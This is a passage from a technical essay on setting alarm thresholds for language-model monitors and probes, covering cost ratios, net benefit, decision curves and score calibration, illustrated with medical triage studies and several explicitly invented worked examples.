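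Vickers and colleagues also show how a urologist might justify a range of thresholds from 5% to 20%. About 5% of 70-year-olds have the disease, so a threshold below 5% would mean a biopsy for almost every 70-year-old, which is not what urologists do. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. The urologist adds that the risk of cancer should exceed the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy. That argument is weaker, because it treats an infection and a delayed cancer diagnosis as equally serious.

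When missed errors and false alarms both have a known price, the ratio between them can be calculated directly. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) evaluates a monitor based on a sparse-autoencoder feature, pricing each error that reaches a customer at $50 and each false alarm at $0.42. The ratio is therefore 119 to 1, and the threshold is 0.8%. At the paper's assumed error rate of 2%, having no monitor costs $1,000 per thousand queries, while the best configuration costs $8.96. Flagging every query would produce 980 false alarms per thousand queries and cost only about $412 at the same prices, so it is a tougher comparison for the monitor than having no monitor.

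An existing system can also reveal the ratio its designers had in mind, though some care is needed in reading it. To choose a score threshold for their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the rate of missed attacks. False alarms seem to count ten times as much as misses, but these weights apply to rates. If attacks are rare, each one makes up a large share of all attacks, while each harmless prompt makes up a tiny share of all harmless prompts. With a base rate π, the weights imply a ratio per case of

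L / B = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π

The same weights can imply very different judgements about how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm, depending on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms, and the threshold would be about 0.1%. If one in 100 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as about ten false alarms.

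Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds from Pauker and Kassirer's model have typically seemed implausibly far from those doctors use, which has limited the model's use in clinics. One of their explanations is that the original model leaves out how heavily the person deciding weighs the harms of treatment against those of disease. In their revised formula, a patient who weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily has twice the threshold. Another explanation is double counting, which happens when the definition of the disease includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. The same could happen with a probe if "hazard" meant "a case in which the patient came to harm", because the severity of the harm would then affect both p and L.

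### Inferring the ratio from a model's choices

A language model that recommends for or against urgent care also makes this trade-off, usually without instructions about it. It may estimate a 20% chance of an emergency and still reassure the patient, because it behaves as if the threshold were 50%. The apparent failure to use information is then a disagreement about costs. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested how common such disagreements are by eliciting probabilities and decisions separately.

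They used cases that physicians had written for an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. The 16 versions of each case differed in details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. The main analysis covered 576 versions, of which 64 were emergencies. A wider analysis covered 1,248 versions and counted 640 as emergencies, including many where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department or could see a doctor within a day or two.

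In one query, the researchers asked a model only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning actions or how serious each error would be. In a separate query, they asked for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency department. They repeated the decision query with seven different statements of how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, ranging from 100 times less serious to 100 times more. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations.

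The two sets of answers together reveal a ratio. If a model refers patients when it puts the probability above about 9% and not otherwise, its threshold is 0.09, and turning the formula round gives

L / B = (1 − t) / t ≈ 10

Real decisions do not switch that cleanly, so the researchers fitted a logistic model to them and derived the ratio from it. A single ratio described the behaviour fairly well. Depending on the configuration and the prompt, about 80% to 100% of decisions matched what the recovered ratio and the language model's own probability implied.

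The models' probabilities ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in the main analysis. In the earlier test, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies, with false alarms on about 10% of other cases. The stronger models in the new study caught 94% to 100% by default, with false alarms on 12% to 28%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it referred correctly rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase.

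Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against referral explains much of the service's failure. But a lower threshold alone would normally have added false alarms, and none were added, so the default decisions had probably also made poor use of the model's own probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities would have allowed at the same false alarm rate, and that they could not reproduce the service. The evidence is also weaker than the count of 64 emergencies suggests, because these were 16 versions each of only four cases.

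A recovered ratio describes a model's choices relative to its own probability estimates. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so the ratio may not match the trade-off their patients get. Without instructions, the models' ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety, yet GPT-5-mini identified only 42% of emergencies in the wider analysis. Both results are possible if a model's probabilities are too low. Suppose a model refers patients when it estimates a 20% chance that they need emergency care. If half of the patients given that estimate do need it, the model is acting on a threshold much higher than 20%.

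Stating a ratio in the prompt is an easy alternative to an override, but how well it worked depended on the model. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not enough, especially at extreme ratios. A clinic could try this kind of instruction first and use a probe for the hazards that the model still missed.

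### Objections to pricing errors

A clinic that acts on messages with a 5% chance of a hazard and ignores those with a 4% chance values a caught hazard at between 19 and 24 false alarms, even if it refuses to name a ratio. Stating the ratio at least lets patients and staff dispute it. Many people doubt that there is any exchange rate between a death and a wasted afternoon. Their objection has some force, because a ratio implied by a policy does not justify the policy, and adding up harms ignores who bears them. The refused biologist gets no compensation for a refusal that protects strangers. An operator that cares about this could offer refused users a quick appeal, which would also reduce B.

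If a miss is catastrophic, say a million times as bad as a false alarm, t is about one in a million, and a developer would need millions of labelled cases to show that any group of requests was safer than that. Much smaller ratios can also be a problem. In the invented counts for 1,000 patient messages, the probe raised no alarm on 872, and 8 of those (0.9%) were hazards. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1%, so the clinic should act on these messages as well, which makes the probe useless. Even at the lower score threshold, which catches 38 of the 40 hazards, 2 of the 674 remaining messages (0.3%) are hazards, which is still above t.

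Acting on everything is sometimes the right conclusion, and Anthropic came close to it for biology. But people can reach it too easily by using the cost of a catastrophe as L. A misuse monitor detects help given to an attacker, and most such help does not end in catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe is as bad as 100 million refused requests, and that one in 100,000 instances of help leads to one. L is then 1,000 times B, and t is about 0.1%. Using the full cost of the catastrophe as L would put t at about one in 100 million. Both figures in the example are guesses, but writing them down separately shows which assumptions the threshold depends on.

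Costs also vary from case to case, so a single threshold fits some cases badly. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance plus the bank's 2% income from it. Refusing a fraudulent one saves x and brings a further $20 benefit, because it may prevent more fraud. The threshold is therefore

t = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

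which is 40% for a $10 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment. The bank knows the amount when it decides, so it can calculate a threshold for each payment.

A triage probe with one score for all hazards does not distinguish a possible allergic reaction from a privacy problem. With that score alone, the clinic can do no better than use the average costs of error among messages with similar scores. If it can tell the types of hazard apart, for instance with a separate probe for each, it can give them different thresholds. Kramár and colleagues make a similar distinction in their overall measure of error, which gives false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of only 2, compared with 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

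Finally, the ratios that people or models state may be unstable, and the evidence for this is strong for language models. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four model configurations for the cost ratios behind their medical diagnoses. The stated ratios accounted for 24% to 60% of each model's decisions, while ratios inferred from behaviour accounted for 61% to 82%. Adding an explicit probability to the prompt substantially changed the inferred ratios.

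Small models have more basic difficulties with costs and probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models the same evidence with and without costs. Mentioning the costs shifted the models' probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although costs have no bearing on whether an event will happen. Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. The researchers also withheld one or both costs in half of the problems. The models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of all problems. Training corrected much of this, but an operator should not rely on a small model without that training to supply the cost ratio or to notice when it is missing.

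Clinicians may be more consistent, but they will still disagree with one another. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, argue that evaluators need to assess a model across a range of thresholds when the relative value of the two errors varies between patients or places of use. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for checking language models' spatial reasoning, does this by varying the cost of a missed error from 1 to 200 times the cost of a manual review. Reviewing everything manually costs the same at every ratio, while the cost of each automated method rises with the ratio and eventually exceeds the cost of full review.

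The same comparison applies to the 1,000 patient messages if we set aside the model's own answers. Acting on none of them costs 40L, because all 40 hazards are missed. Acting on the probe's alarms costs 96B + 8L, and acting on every message costs 960B. Acting on the probe's alarms has the lowest cost when L is between 3 and 108 times B, which corresponds to thresholds between about 0.9% and 25%. A nurse who thinks a caught hazard is worth 10 false alarms and a manager who thinks it is worth 50 can therefore agree to use the probe at this setting. If one of them thought it was worth 200, they would disagree about what to do. Vickers and colleagues use a measure called net benefit to make this comparison at every threshold in a plausible range, and plot the results as a decision curve.

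## Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit lets the nurse and the manager make the comparison they needed by giving each policy one number at each threshold probability t. A decision curve plots that number across a range of thresholds.

The method comes from medicine. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) traces net benefit to an 1884 paper by C. S. Peirce on measuring the success of predictions. Vickers and Elkin introduced the curve in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) and applied it to models that predict whether a prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. They wanted a measure that reflects the consequences of decisions but needs no data beyond the cases used to test the model. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues,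 2023) reports that by 2023, close to 2,000 papers a year mentioned the method in their abstracts.

Published evaluations of language-model probes seem to use net benefit rarely, if at all. McKenzie and colleagues compare their probes with other monitors on detection performance and computing cost. Basu and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) lists TRIPOD+AI among the guidelines that recommend or at least mention decision curves. The main results of the triage study are sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, but its published counts are enough to calculate net benefit.

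### From the threshold to the formula

Take N cases and compare a policy with never acting at all. Each hazard the policy catches, a true positive (TP), saves L, the extra loss from a miss. Each false positive (FP) costs B, the cost of a needless intervention. The total gain is TP × L − FP × B. Dividing by N gives the gain per case, and dividing by L expresses it in units of one caught hazard:

TP/N − FP/N × B/L

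The threshold already contains the ratio of the two costs. Since t = B/(B + L), it follows that 1 − t = L/(B + L), and so B/L = t/(1 − t). Therefore

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is an exchange rate between false alarms and caught hazards. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one caught hazard. Vickers and colleagues compare the calculation to working out the profit of a wine importer, who has to convert euros spent in France into dollars before subtracting them from dollars earned in the United States.

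Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.02 is equivalent to catching 20 hazards per 1,000 cases with no false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, a policy could reach that figure by catching 30 hazards and raising 90 false alarms, or by catching 25 and raising 45. These two policies have the same net benefit, though a clinic short of nurses might prefer the second.

No policy can do better than catching every hazard with no false alarms, so the maximum net benefit equals the base rate. Kerr and colleagues divide net benefit by this maximum to get standardised net benefit, which they find easier to interpret.

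### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw a decision curve for a model that gives probabilities, an evaluator picks a threshold, treats every case at or above it as positive, counts the true and false positives, and calculates the net benefit. The evaluator then repeats this across a range of thresholds. The threshold determines both which cases count as positive and how much weight each false positive gets. This works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a model's answer recommends action, the counts stay the same at every threshold and only the weight changes.

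The evaluator then adds curves for the two default policies. Acting on no case has a net benefit of zero at every threshold t. The curve for acting on every case starts at the base rate when t is zero and falls to zero when t equals the base rate. Someone whose threshold is 6%, and who knows only that 6% of messages are hazards, therefore has no reason to prefer acting on all of them to acting on none.

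A reader should first choose a threshold and then see which curve is highest there. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest relabelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference". In their prostate example, doctors towards the left of the horizontal axis worry more about missing a cancer, and those towards the right worry more about an unnecessary biopsy.

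A signal may be informative and still be of little use. A tutorial from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center uses data on 750 patients with a gene mutation that raises their risk of cancer, 14% of whom have the disease. A family history of cancer is a statistically significant predictor. The tutorial takes 5% to 35% as the reasonable range of risk thresholds for a biopsy, but family history has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one only between about 13% and 20%. The tutorial concludes that clinics should not use family history alone to choose whom to biopsy, because doing so would help some patients and harm others.

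### Qwen's answers to 200 real messages

On the 200 real messages in Basu and colleagues' study, Qwen's answers urged action on 3 of the 12 hazards and 18 of the 188 harmless messages. These counts use the original keyword list, and a more generous reading of the answers could change them.

Suppose the clinic escalates a message to a nurse whenever Qwen's answer urges action. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is

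3/200 − 18/200 × 1/9 = 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005

In 1,000 such messages, the answers would catch 15 hazards and raise 90 false alarms. The false alarms offset 10 of the 15 catches, so the net benefit is equivalent to catching 5 hazards with no false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 messages at four thresholds.

| Threshold t | Follow the answers | Escalate everything | Escalate nothing |
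|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | −44.4 | 0 |
| 20% | −7.5 | −175.0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1%, catching one hazard is worth 99 false alarms, and the nurse should read every message because the answers miss too many hazards. At 20%, catching one hazard is worth only four false alarms, and the clinic would do better to ignore Qwen's warnings.

Of the 21 messages on which Qwen urged action, 3 were hazards (14.3%). Of the 179 it passed, 9 were hazards (5.0%). The best policy changes when t crosses either of these shares, and following the answers is the best of the three policies only when t lies between them. This suits a clinic that thinks catching one hazard is worth between 6 and 19 false alarms.

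Hoessly shows why this holds in general. Let s be the share of cases that a policy flags and r the hazard rate among them. Then TP/N = s × r and FP/N = s × (1 − r), and the formula simplifies to

net benefit = s × (r − t) / (1 − t)

The result is positive exactly when r is greater than t, so a policy beats doing nothing if the cases it flags are hazardous often enough to justify acting on them. Similarly, it beats acting on everything exactly when the hazard rate among the cases it leaves alone is below t. A clinician can check both conditions without calculating net benefit.

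The 200 real messages also give a very different result from the full set of 400. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of the answers on all 400 messages is 151 per 1,000, about thirty times as high. Most of the difference arises because 36% of the full set are hazards. Medical researchers meet the same problem in case-control studies, where they decide how many people with and without a disease to include. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, adapted the method to such studies. The evaluator can take the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) from the test set and the base rate π from the population the monitor will serve:

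net benefit = TPR × π − FPR × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

With Qwen's rates on all 400 messages and a base rate of 6%, this gives 10.8 per 1,000. That is much closer to the 5.0 measured on the real messages, but still about twice as high. Qwen caught 47% of the physician-written hazards and only 25% of the real ones, and changing the base rate cannot correct for that difference.

### What an override adds

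Now suppose a probe scores the 179 messages that Qwen's answers passed, and the clinic escalates those with high scores as well. Basu and colleagues did not report the probe's errors on the real messages separately, so the following counts are invented. The probe catches 6 of the 9 missed hazards and raises false alarms on 17 of the 170 harmless messages. The clinic still acts on Qwen's own warnings, which are the same with and without the probe, so they drop out of the difference:

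gain from the override = 6/200 − 17/200 × t/(1 − t)

Of the 23 messages that only the probe flags, 6 are hazards, so the gain is positive when t is below 6/23, or about 26%. This is Hoessly's first condition applied to those 23 messages.

| Threshold t | Gain from the override | Answers plus override | Best policy without the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.1 | 43.2 | 50.5 (escalate everything) |
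| 5% | 25.5 | 35.8 | 10.5 (escalate everything) |
| 10% | 20.6 | 25.6 | 5.0 (follow the answers) |
| 20% | 8.8 | 1.3 | 0 (escalate nothing) |

The figures are again per 1,000 messages. At a threshold of 10%, the answers alone give 8% of the maximum possible net benefit, and adding the override raises this to 43%.

An override can improve on the model's answers without being the best policy. At a threshold of 1%, the override adds the equivalent of 29 caught hazards, but having the nurse read everything is still better. The combined policy leaves 3 hazards among 156 unread messages (1.9%), so it beats reading everything only when the threshold is above 1.9%.

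A similar problem arises at high thresholds. The combined policy flags 44 messages, of which 9 are hazards (20.5%). If t is 23%, the override still improves on the answers alone, because 26% of the alarms it adds are correct. But the combined policy is worse than escalating nothing, because the clinic also acts on Qwen's own warnings, only 14% of which are correct. The clinic would do better to escalate only the 23 messages that the probe adds. Still, the probe widens the range of thresholds in which an automated policy is the best choice from 5.0–14.3% to 1.9–20.5%.

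If nurses already read every message, the clinic may care more about saving their time. For that case, Vickers and colleagues recommend in their guide reporting the number of needless interventions avoided, calculated by dividing the difference in net benefit by t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 5%, the combined policy's net benefit is higher than that of reading everything by the equivalent of 25.3 caught hazards per 1,000 messages. One caught hazard is worth 19 false alarms at this threshold, so the gain is equivalent to sparing the nurses 480 harmless messages per 1,000 without missing any hazards.

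### Why both extreme policies belong in the comparison

Comparing a monitor with only one of the two extreme policies, flagging every output or flagging none, can make it look much better than it is. The monitor in *From Correlation to Cause* checks customer-service replies drafted by a language model and flags some for a senior agent to review. The paper prices a missed error at $50 and a false alarm at $0.42. It compares the monitor's cost of $8.96 per 1,000 drafts only with the $1,000 cost of having no monitor, and reports a saving of 99.1%.

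Reviewing every draft, at about $412, needs no monitor and saves $588, or 59% of what the monitor saves. The monitor's advantage over the best simple policy is therefore about $403 per 1,000 drafts, compared with the reported $991. The monitor is still worth having on these figures, but an operator deciding whether to build one should use the $403 figure.

Reviewing everything is the harder extreme policy to beat when the base rate of errors is above the threshold, and doing nothing is harder to beat when it is below. The threshold here is about 0.8%, so at an error rate of 2%, the policy to beat is reviewing everything. At 0.5%, the lowest rate considered in the paper, it would be doing nothing, which would cost $250 compared with $418 for reviewing everything.

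The omission also affects the paper's break-even analysis, in which the monitor pays for itself if a missed error costs more than $0.05. Above about $2,300 per missed error, reviewing every draft is cheaper than using the monitor at that setting. The reported false positive rate is 0.00, so nearly all of the $8.96 must come from missed errors, at a rate of about 0.18 per 1,000 drafts. Reviewing every draft misses no errors, so its cost doesn't rise with the cost of a miss.

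These calculations depend on assumed weights for benefits and harms, and the detection rate is also doubtful. The experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. The model answered every prompt correctly in the sample the paper reports. The monitor tests measured whether a feature responds when a particular name is the correct answer, not whether it detects that the model has chosen the wrong name.

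In some medical studies, comparing a model with acting on everyone has reversed the conclusion about whether to use it. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUROC was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear which one a doctor should use. The decision curve showed that neither was better than a biopsy for every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a risk of cancer that high before agreeing to a biopsy.

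Sometimes it is impossible to act on every alarm. The formula gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, so it doesn't account for an overloaded nurse who starts to skim. Millard and Flach note that when an operator can do only a fixed number of reviews, it may make more sense to set the threshold from that number.

### What the curve takes for granted

A decision curve does not determine what the threshold should be. Net benefit usually falls as t rises, so someone who picks the threshold with the highest net benefit will end up near zero. Kerr and colleagues explain that this is a mistake because the curve is drawn only from each person's predicted risk and actual outcome, which contain no information about how much good or harm an intervention does. They also warn against choosing the threshold at which a model's net benefit most exceeds that of the extreme policies.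 In the override example, that would mean choosing 6% because the probe is most useful there, regardless of how much harm a missed emergency does.

Net benefit can, however, help choose the score threshold once t is fixed. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patient messages, the probe caught 32 of 40 hazards with 96 false alarms at one setting, and 38 with 288 false alarms at a lower one. If t is 5%, the higher setting has a net benefit of 26.9 hazards and the lower one 22.8. If t is 1%, the figures are 31.0 and 35.1. The lower setting is better whenever t is below about 3%. Millard and Flach propose plotting the best achievable net benefit at every t, a curve they call the upper envelope. The gap between a model's curve and its envelope shows how much recalibrating the scores could increase net benefit without changing the model.

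The formula also assumes that every caught hazard brings the same benefit and every false alarm does the same harm. When these differ between two groups of patients, reading one curve at two thresholds can give the wrong net benefit for each group, as Kerr and colleagues show. In their example, a model's curve for the whole population gives a net benefit of 0.196 at a threshold of 40%, but the correct figure for the group with that threshold is 0.143. At 60%, the population curve gives 0.134, and the correct figure for the other group is 0.191. The model's risk scores are distributed differently in the two groups, so each needs its own curve. A triage service that wants different thresholds for allergic reactions and privacy problems should likewise evaluate its probe separately on each.

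Each curve also describes a single action, because the threshold depends on the action's drawbacks and how well it works. Vickers and colleagues' guide gives the example of a drug that prevents one in ten heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, treatment makes sense only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented two in ten, the threshold would be 5%. A clinic cannot use one curve to choose between reassurance, a nurse and an ambulance, but it can compare the options two at a time.

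The basic formula leaves out the burden of running the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests a doctor would be willing to run to find one case if the test were perfect, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from net benefit. If the answer is 30 MRI scans for each high-grade cancer, the deduction is 1/30, or 0.033, which could cancel the benefit of many models. The deduction for a probe is tiny. For example, a clinic willing to score 100,000 messages to find one emergency would subtract 0.00001. A monitor that needs a second large model would have a larger deduction because it takes more compute to run than a probe.

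### How much 12 hazards can settle

The range of 5.0% to 14.3% for following Qwen's answers is imprecise because it depends on only three correct warnings. The range would have been 5.6% to 10% if Qwen had caught two of the 12 hazards, and 4.0% to 21.7% if it had caught five. If it had caught only one, following the answers would not have been best at any threshold. Basu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 59% for the share of real hazards that Qwen catches, which covers all these possibilities.

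Statisticians disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. Hoessly advises showing it, for example with bootstrap bands, which come from recalculating the curve on many random resamples of the data. In a 2019 editorial, Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat nobody.

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues reply that a confidence interval should not decide which policy to use. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. The first has arrived in time on 70% of trips and the second on 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they can't wait for more data. A doctor with a patient in the room also has to choose using the data available.

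They also show how much data a significance test would require. Their hypothetical prostate model, tested on 600 men, would spare the equivalent of 9 biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10%. A study would have to be four or five times larger to show that the model was significantly better than biopsying everyone. At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 patients would probably be too few. Insisting on significance would therefore keep useful models out of clinics. They propose using uncertainty to decide whether more research is worthwhile, for instance by calculating the probability that the preferred policy is the best.

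If we assume uniform priors for the hazard rates among the messages Qwen flags and among those it passes, the counts imply a probability of about 80% that following Qwen's answers beats both extreme policies at a threshold of 10%. That is a reason to follow the answers for now and to collect more labelled messages.

The reply is persuasive for a choice between policies that are already available, but it has limits. Vickers and colleagues want good statistical evidence that a model predicts the outcome at all before it enters the comparison. Qwen's answers to the real messages barely meet that standard, since the correlation between its warnings and the physicians' labels was 0.10 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.30). Unlike the statistician at the bus stop, a clinic considering a new probe can also record the probe's scores for a few months without acting on them. Patients get no benefit from the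 probe during that time, so the delay makes sense only if there is real doubt about whether the probe helps.

Testing a probe on its own training data would make the curve too optimistic, especially if the probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) compared corrections for this in simulations, and repeated tenfold cross-validation worked best. In this method, the evaluator splits the data into ten parts, tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine, and repeats the process with new splits.

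### Cost curves and the Brier score

Machine-learning researchers developed their own way of plotting performance against costs. A cost curve shows expected loss instead of net benefit, so lower is better. Millard and Flach compare decision curves with one version, the Brier curve, which also uses t as the score threshold. If π is the base rate, the loss is

Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × π × (1 − TPR) + t × (1 − π) × FPR]

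and it is related to net benefit by

net benefit = π − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t))

For Qwen's answers at a threshold of 10%, the Brier loss is 0.099, so the second formula gives a net benefit of 0.06 − 0.055 = 0.005, the same as before. At any one threshold, the two measures rank policies in the same order.

Net benefit and the Brier curve differ when used to compare the size of an improvement at two thresholds. Net benefit always gives a caught hazard a weight of 1 and changes the weight of a false alarm with the threshold. The Brier curve keeps the sum of the weights for a missed hazard and a false alarm constant. In an example from Millard and Flach, one model correctly classifies 10 more positive cases per 100 than another at a threshold of 0.1, and 10 more negative cases per 100 at a threshold of 0.9. The Brier curve shows the same improvement at both thresholds, while the gain in net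 benefit is 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the second. Millard and Flach conclude that differences in net benefit are not comparable across thresholds.

A unit of net benefit may be worth different amounts to two clinics with different thresholds, depending on why the thresholds differ. If the clinics agree on the value of catching an emergency but one has busier nurses, the unit is worth the same to both. Its worth differs when they disagree about how bad a missed emergency is.

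The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a hazard counted as 1 and a harmless case as 0. A single number is convenient for comparing probes, but the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 50%, at which a clinic would ask a nurse to look only if an emergency was more likely than not. A probe with the better Brier score can therefore be the worse choice at a threshold of 5%.

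## Turning a probe score into a probability

The threshold t is a probability, so a clinic can compare a probe's score with it directly only if the score is also a probability, which it usually isn't. Training tends to push a probe's scores too close to 0 or 1, and hazards often make up a much larger share of the training set than of the messages the probe scores in use. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean a 10% chance of a hazard, or far less.

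### Comparing scores with outcomes

To check calibration, an evaluator groups labelled cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that are hazards. The counts below, for 1,000 patient messages, are invented.

| Score | Average score | Messages | Hazards | Share of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 720 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 110 | 5 | 4.5% |
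| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.90 | 60 | 30 | 50% |

If the probe were calibrated, the average score in each band would match the share of hazards in that band. Here the scores are too high in every band. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of messages in each band. The ECE here is 0.164.

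The probe still ranks messages well, with an AUROC of about 0.86. Halving every score would change the ECE but not the AUROC, because the messages would stay in the same order.

The Brier score reflects this problem. If every message has its band's average score, the probe's Brier score is 0.086. Giving every message a probability of 6% would produce a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.056, even though it wouldn't help identify the dangerous messages. Replacing each band's score with its actual share of hazards would remove about half of the probe's 0.086. Millard and Flach call this part calibration loss. The rest is refinement loss, which only a more informative probe could reduce.

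### Refitting the scores

Platt scaling corrects scores with a curve that has two adjustable numbers. It needs labelled cases that played no part in training the probe, because scores on the training examples look better than they should. The evaluator converts each score s to its log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which for a linear probe is the weighted sum plus the bias. The corrected probability is

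p = σ(a × z + c)

A fitting procedure finds the values of a and c that make the observed labels most likely. An a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards 0.5, and a negative c lowers the result. With a = 0.5 and c = −1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.79.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that this version leaves scores unchanged if they are already calibrated, with a = 1 and c = 0. The paper also reduces the number of labels needed by splitting the cases into ten parts, as in cross-validation, so that no case influences its own correction. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt scaling approaches perfect calibration as the number of held-out cases grows, even for classifiers with very many weights.

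Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. The evaluator sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and writes 1 for each hazard and 0 for each harmless case. Suppose seven messages give 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The third value is higher than the fourth, so the procedure replaces both with their average, ½. That is still higher than the fifth value, so it averages all three and gets ⅓. The resulting probabilities never fall as the score rises: 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The method can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. In this example, it gives the highest scores a 100% chance of a hazard based on only two messages.

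Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried both methods in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on four open models to predict whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. The training examples were in textbook prose, and the tests used new questions in four writing styles. The table gives the average ECE across the four models.

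| Writing style | Raw score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Half of the answers were correct in both training and testing, so a change in base rate cannot explain the errors in the raw probabilities. Overfitting is a more likely cause. The probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had 3,584 weights and only 800 training examples, so it could separate the examples almost perfectly and push their scores to the extremes. On one question about p-values, a probe on another model gave the wrong answer a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored higher because this kind of rescaling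 does not change the order of the scores.

Researchers usually consider an ECE below 0.05 good, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and style met that standard after Platt scaling. However, the standard is too strict for such small tests. Each test had 100 cases, or about ten per band if evenly spread, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. The errors before Platt scaling are too large to be due to chance, but much of the error that remains afterward could be.

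Calibration also varies widely between tasks. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text. In *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of a risk scorer from 0.085 to 0.013 on 128 held-out cases, though that scorer does not read activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), linear probes predicted whether a model acting as a judge had reached the right verdict. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the probes were better calibrated than every alternative tested. A clinic cannot infer from these results how well calibrated its own probe is.

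### Correcting for the base rate

A probe can be perfectly calibrated on its training population and still give the wrong probabilities in a clinic. Hazards made up 36% of the messages Basu and colleagues used to train their probe, but only 6% of the real messages among them. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which keeps the evidence in the message and replaces the prior odds, those implied by the base rate:

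corrected odds = score odds × (deployment prior odds / training prior odds)

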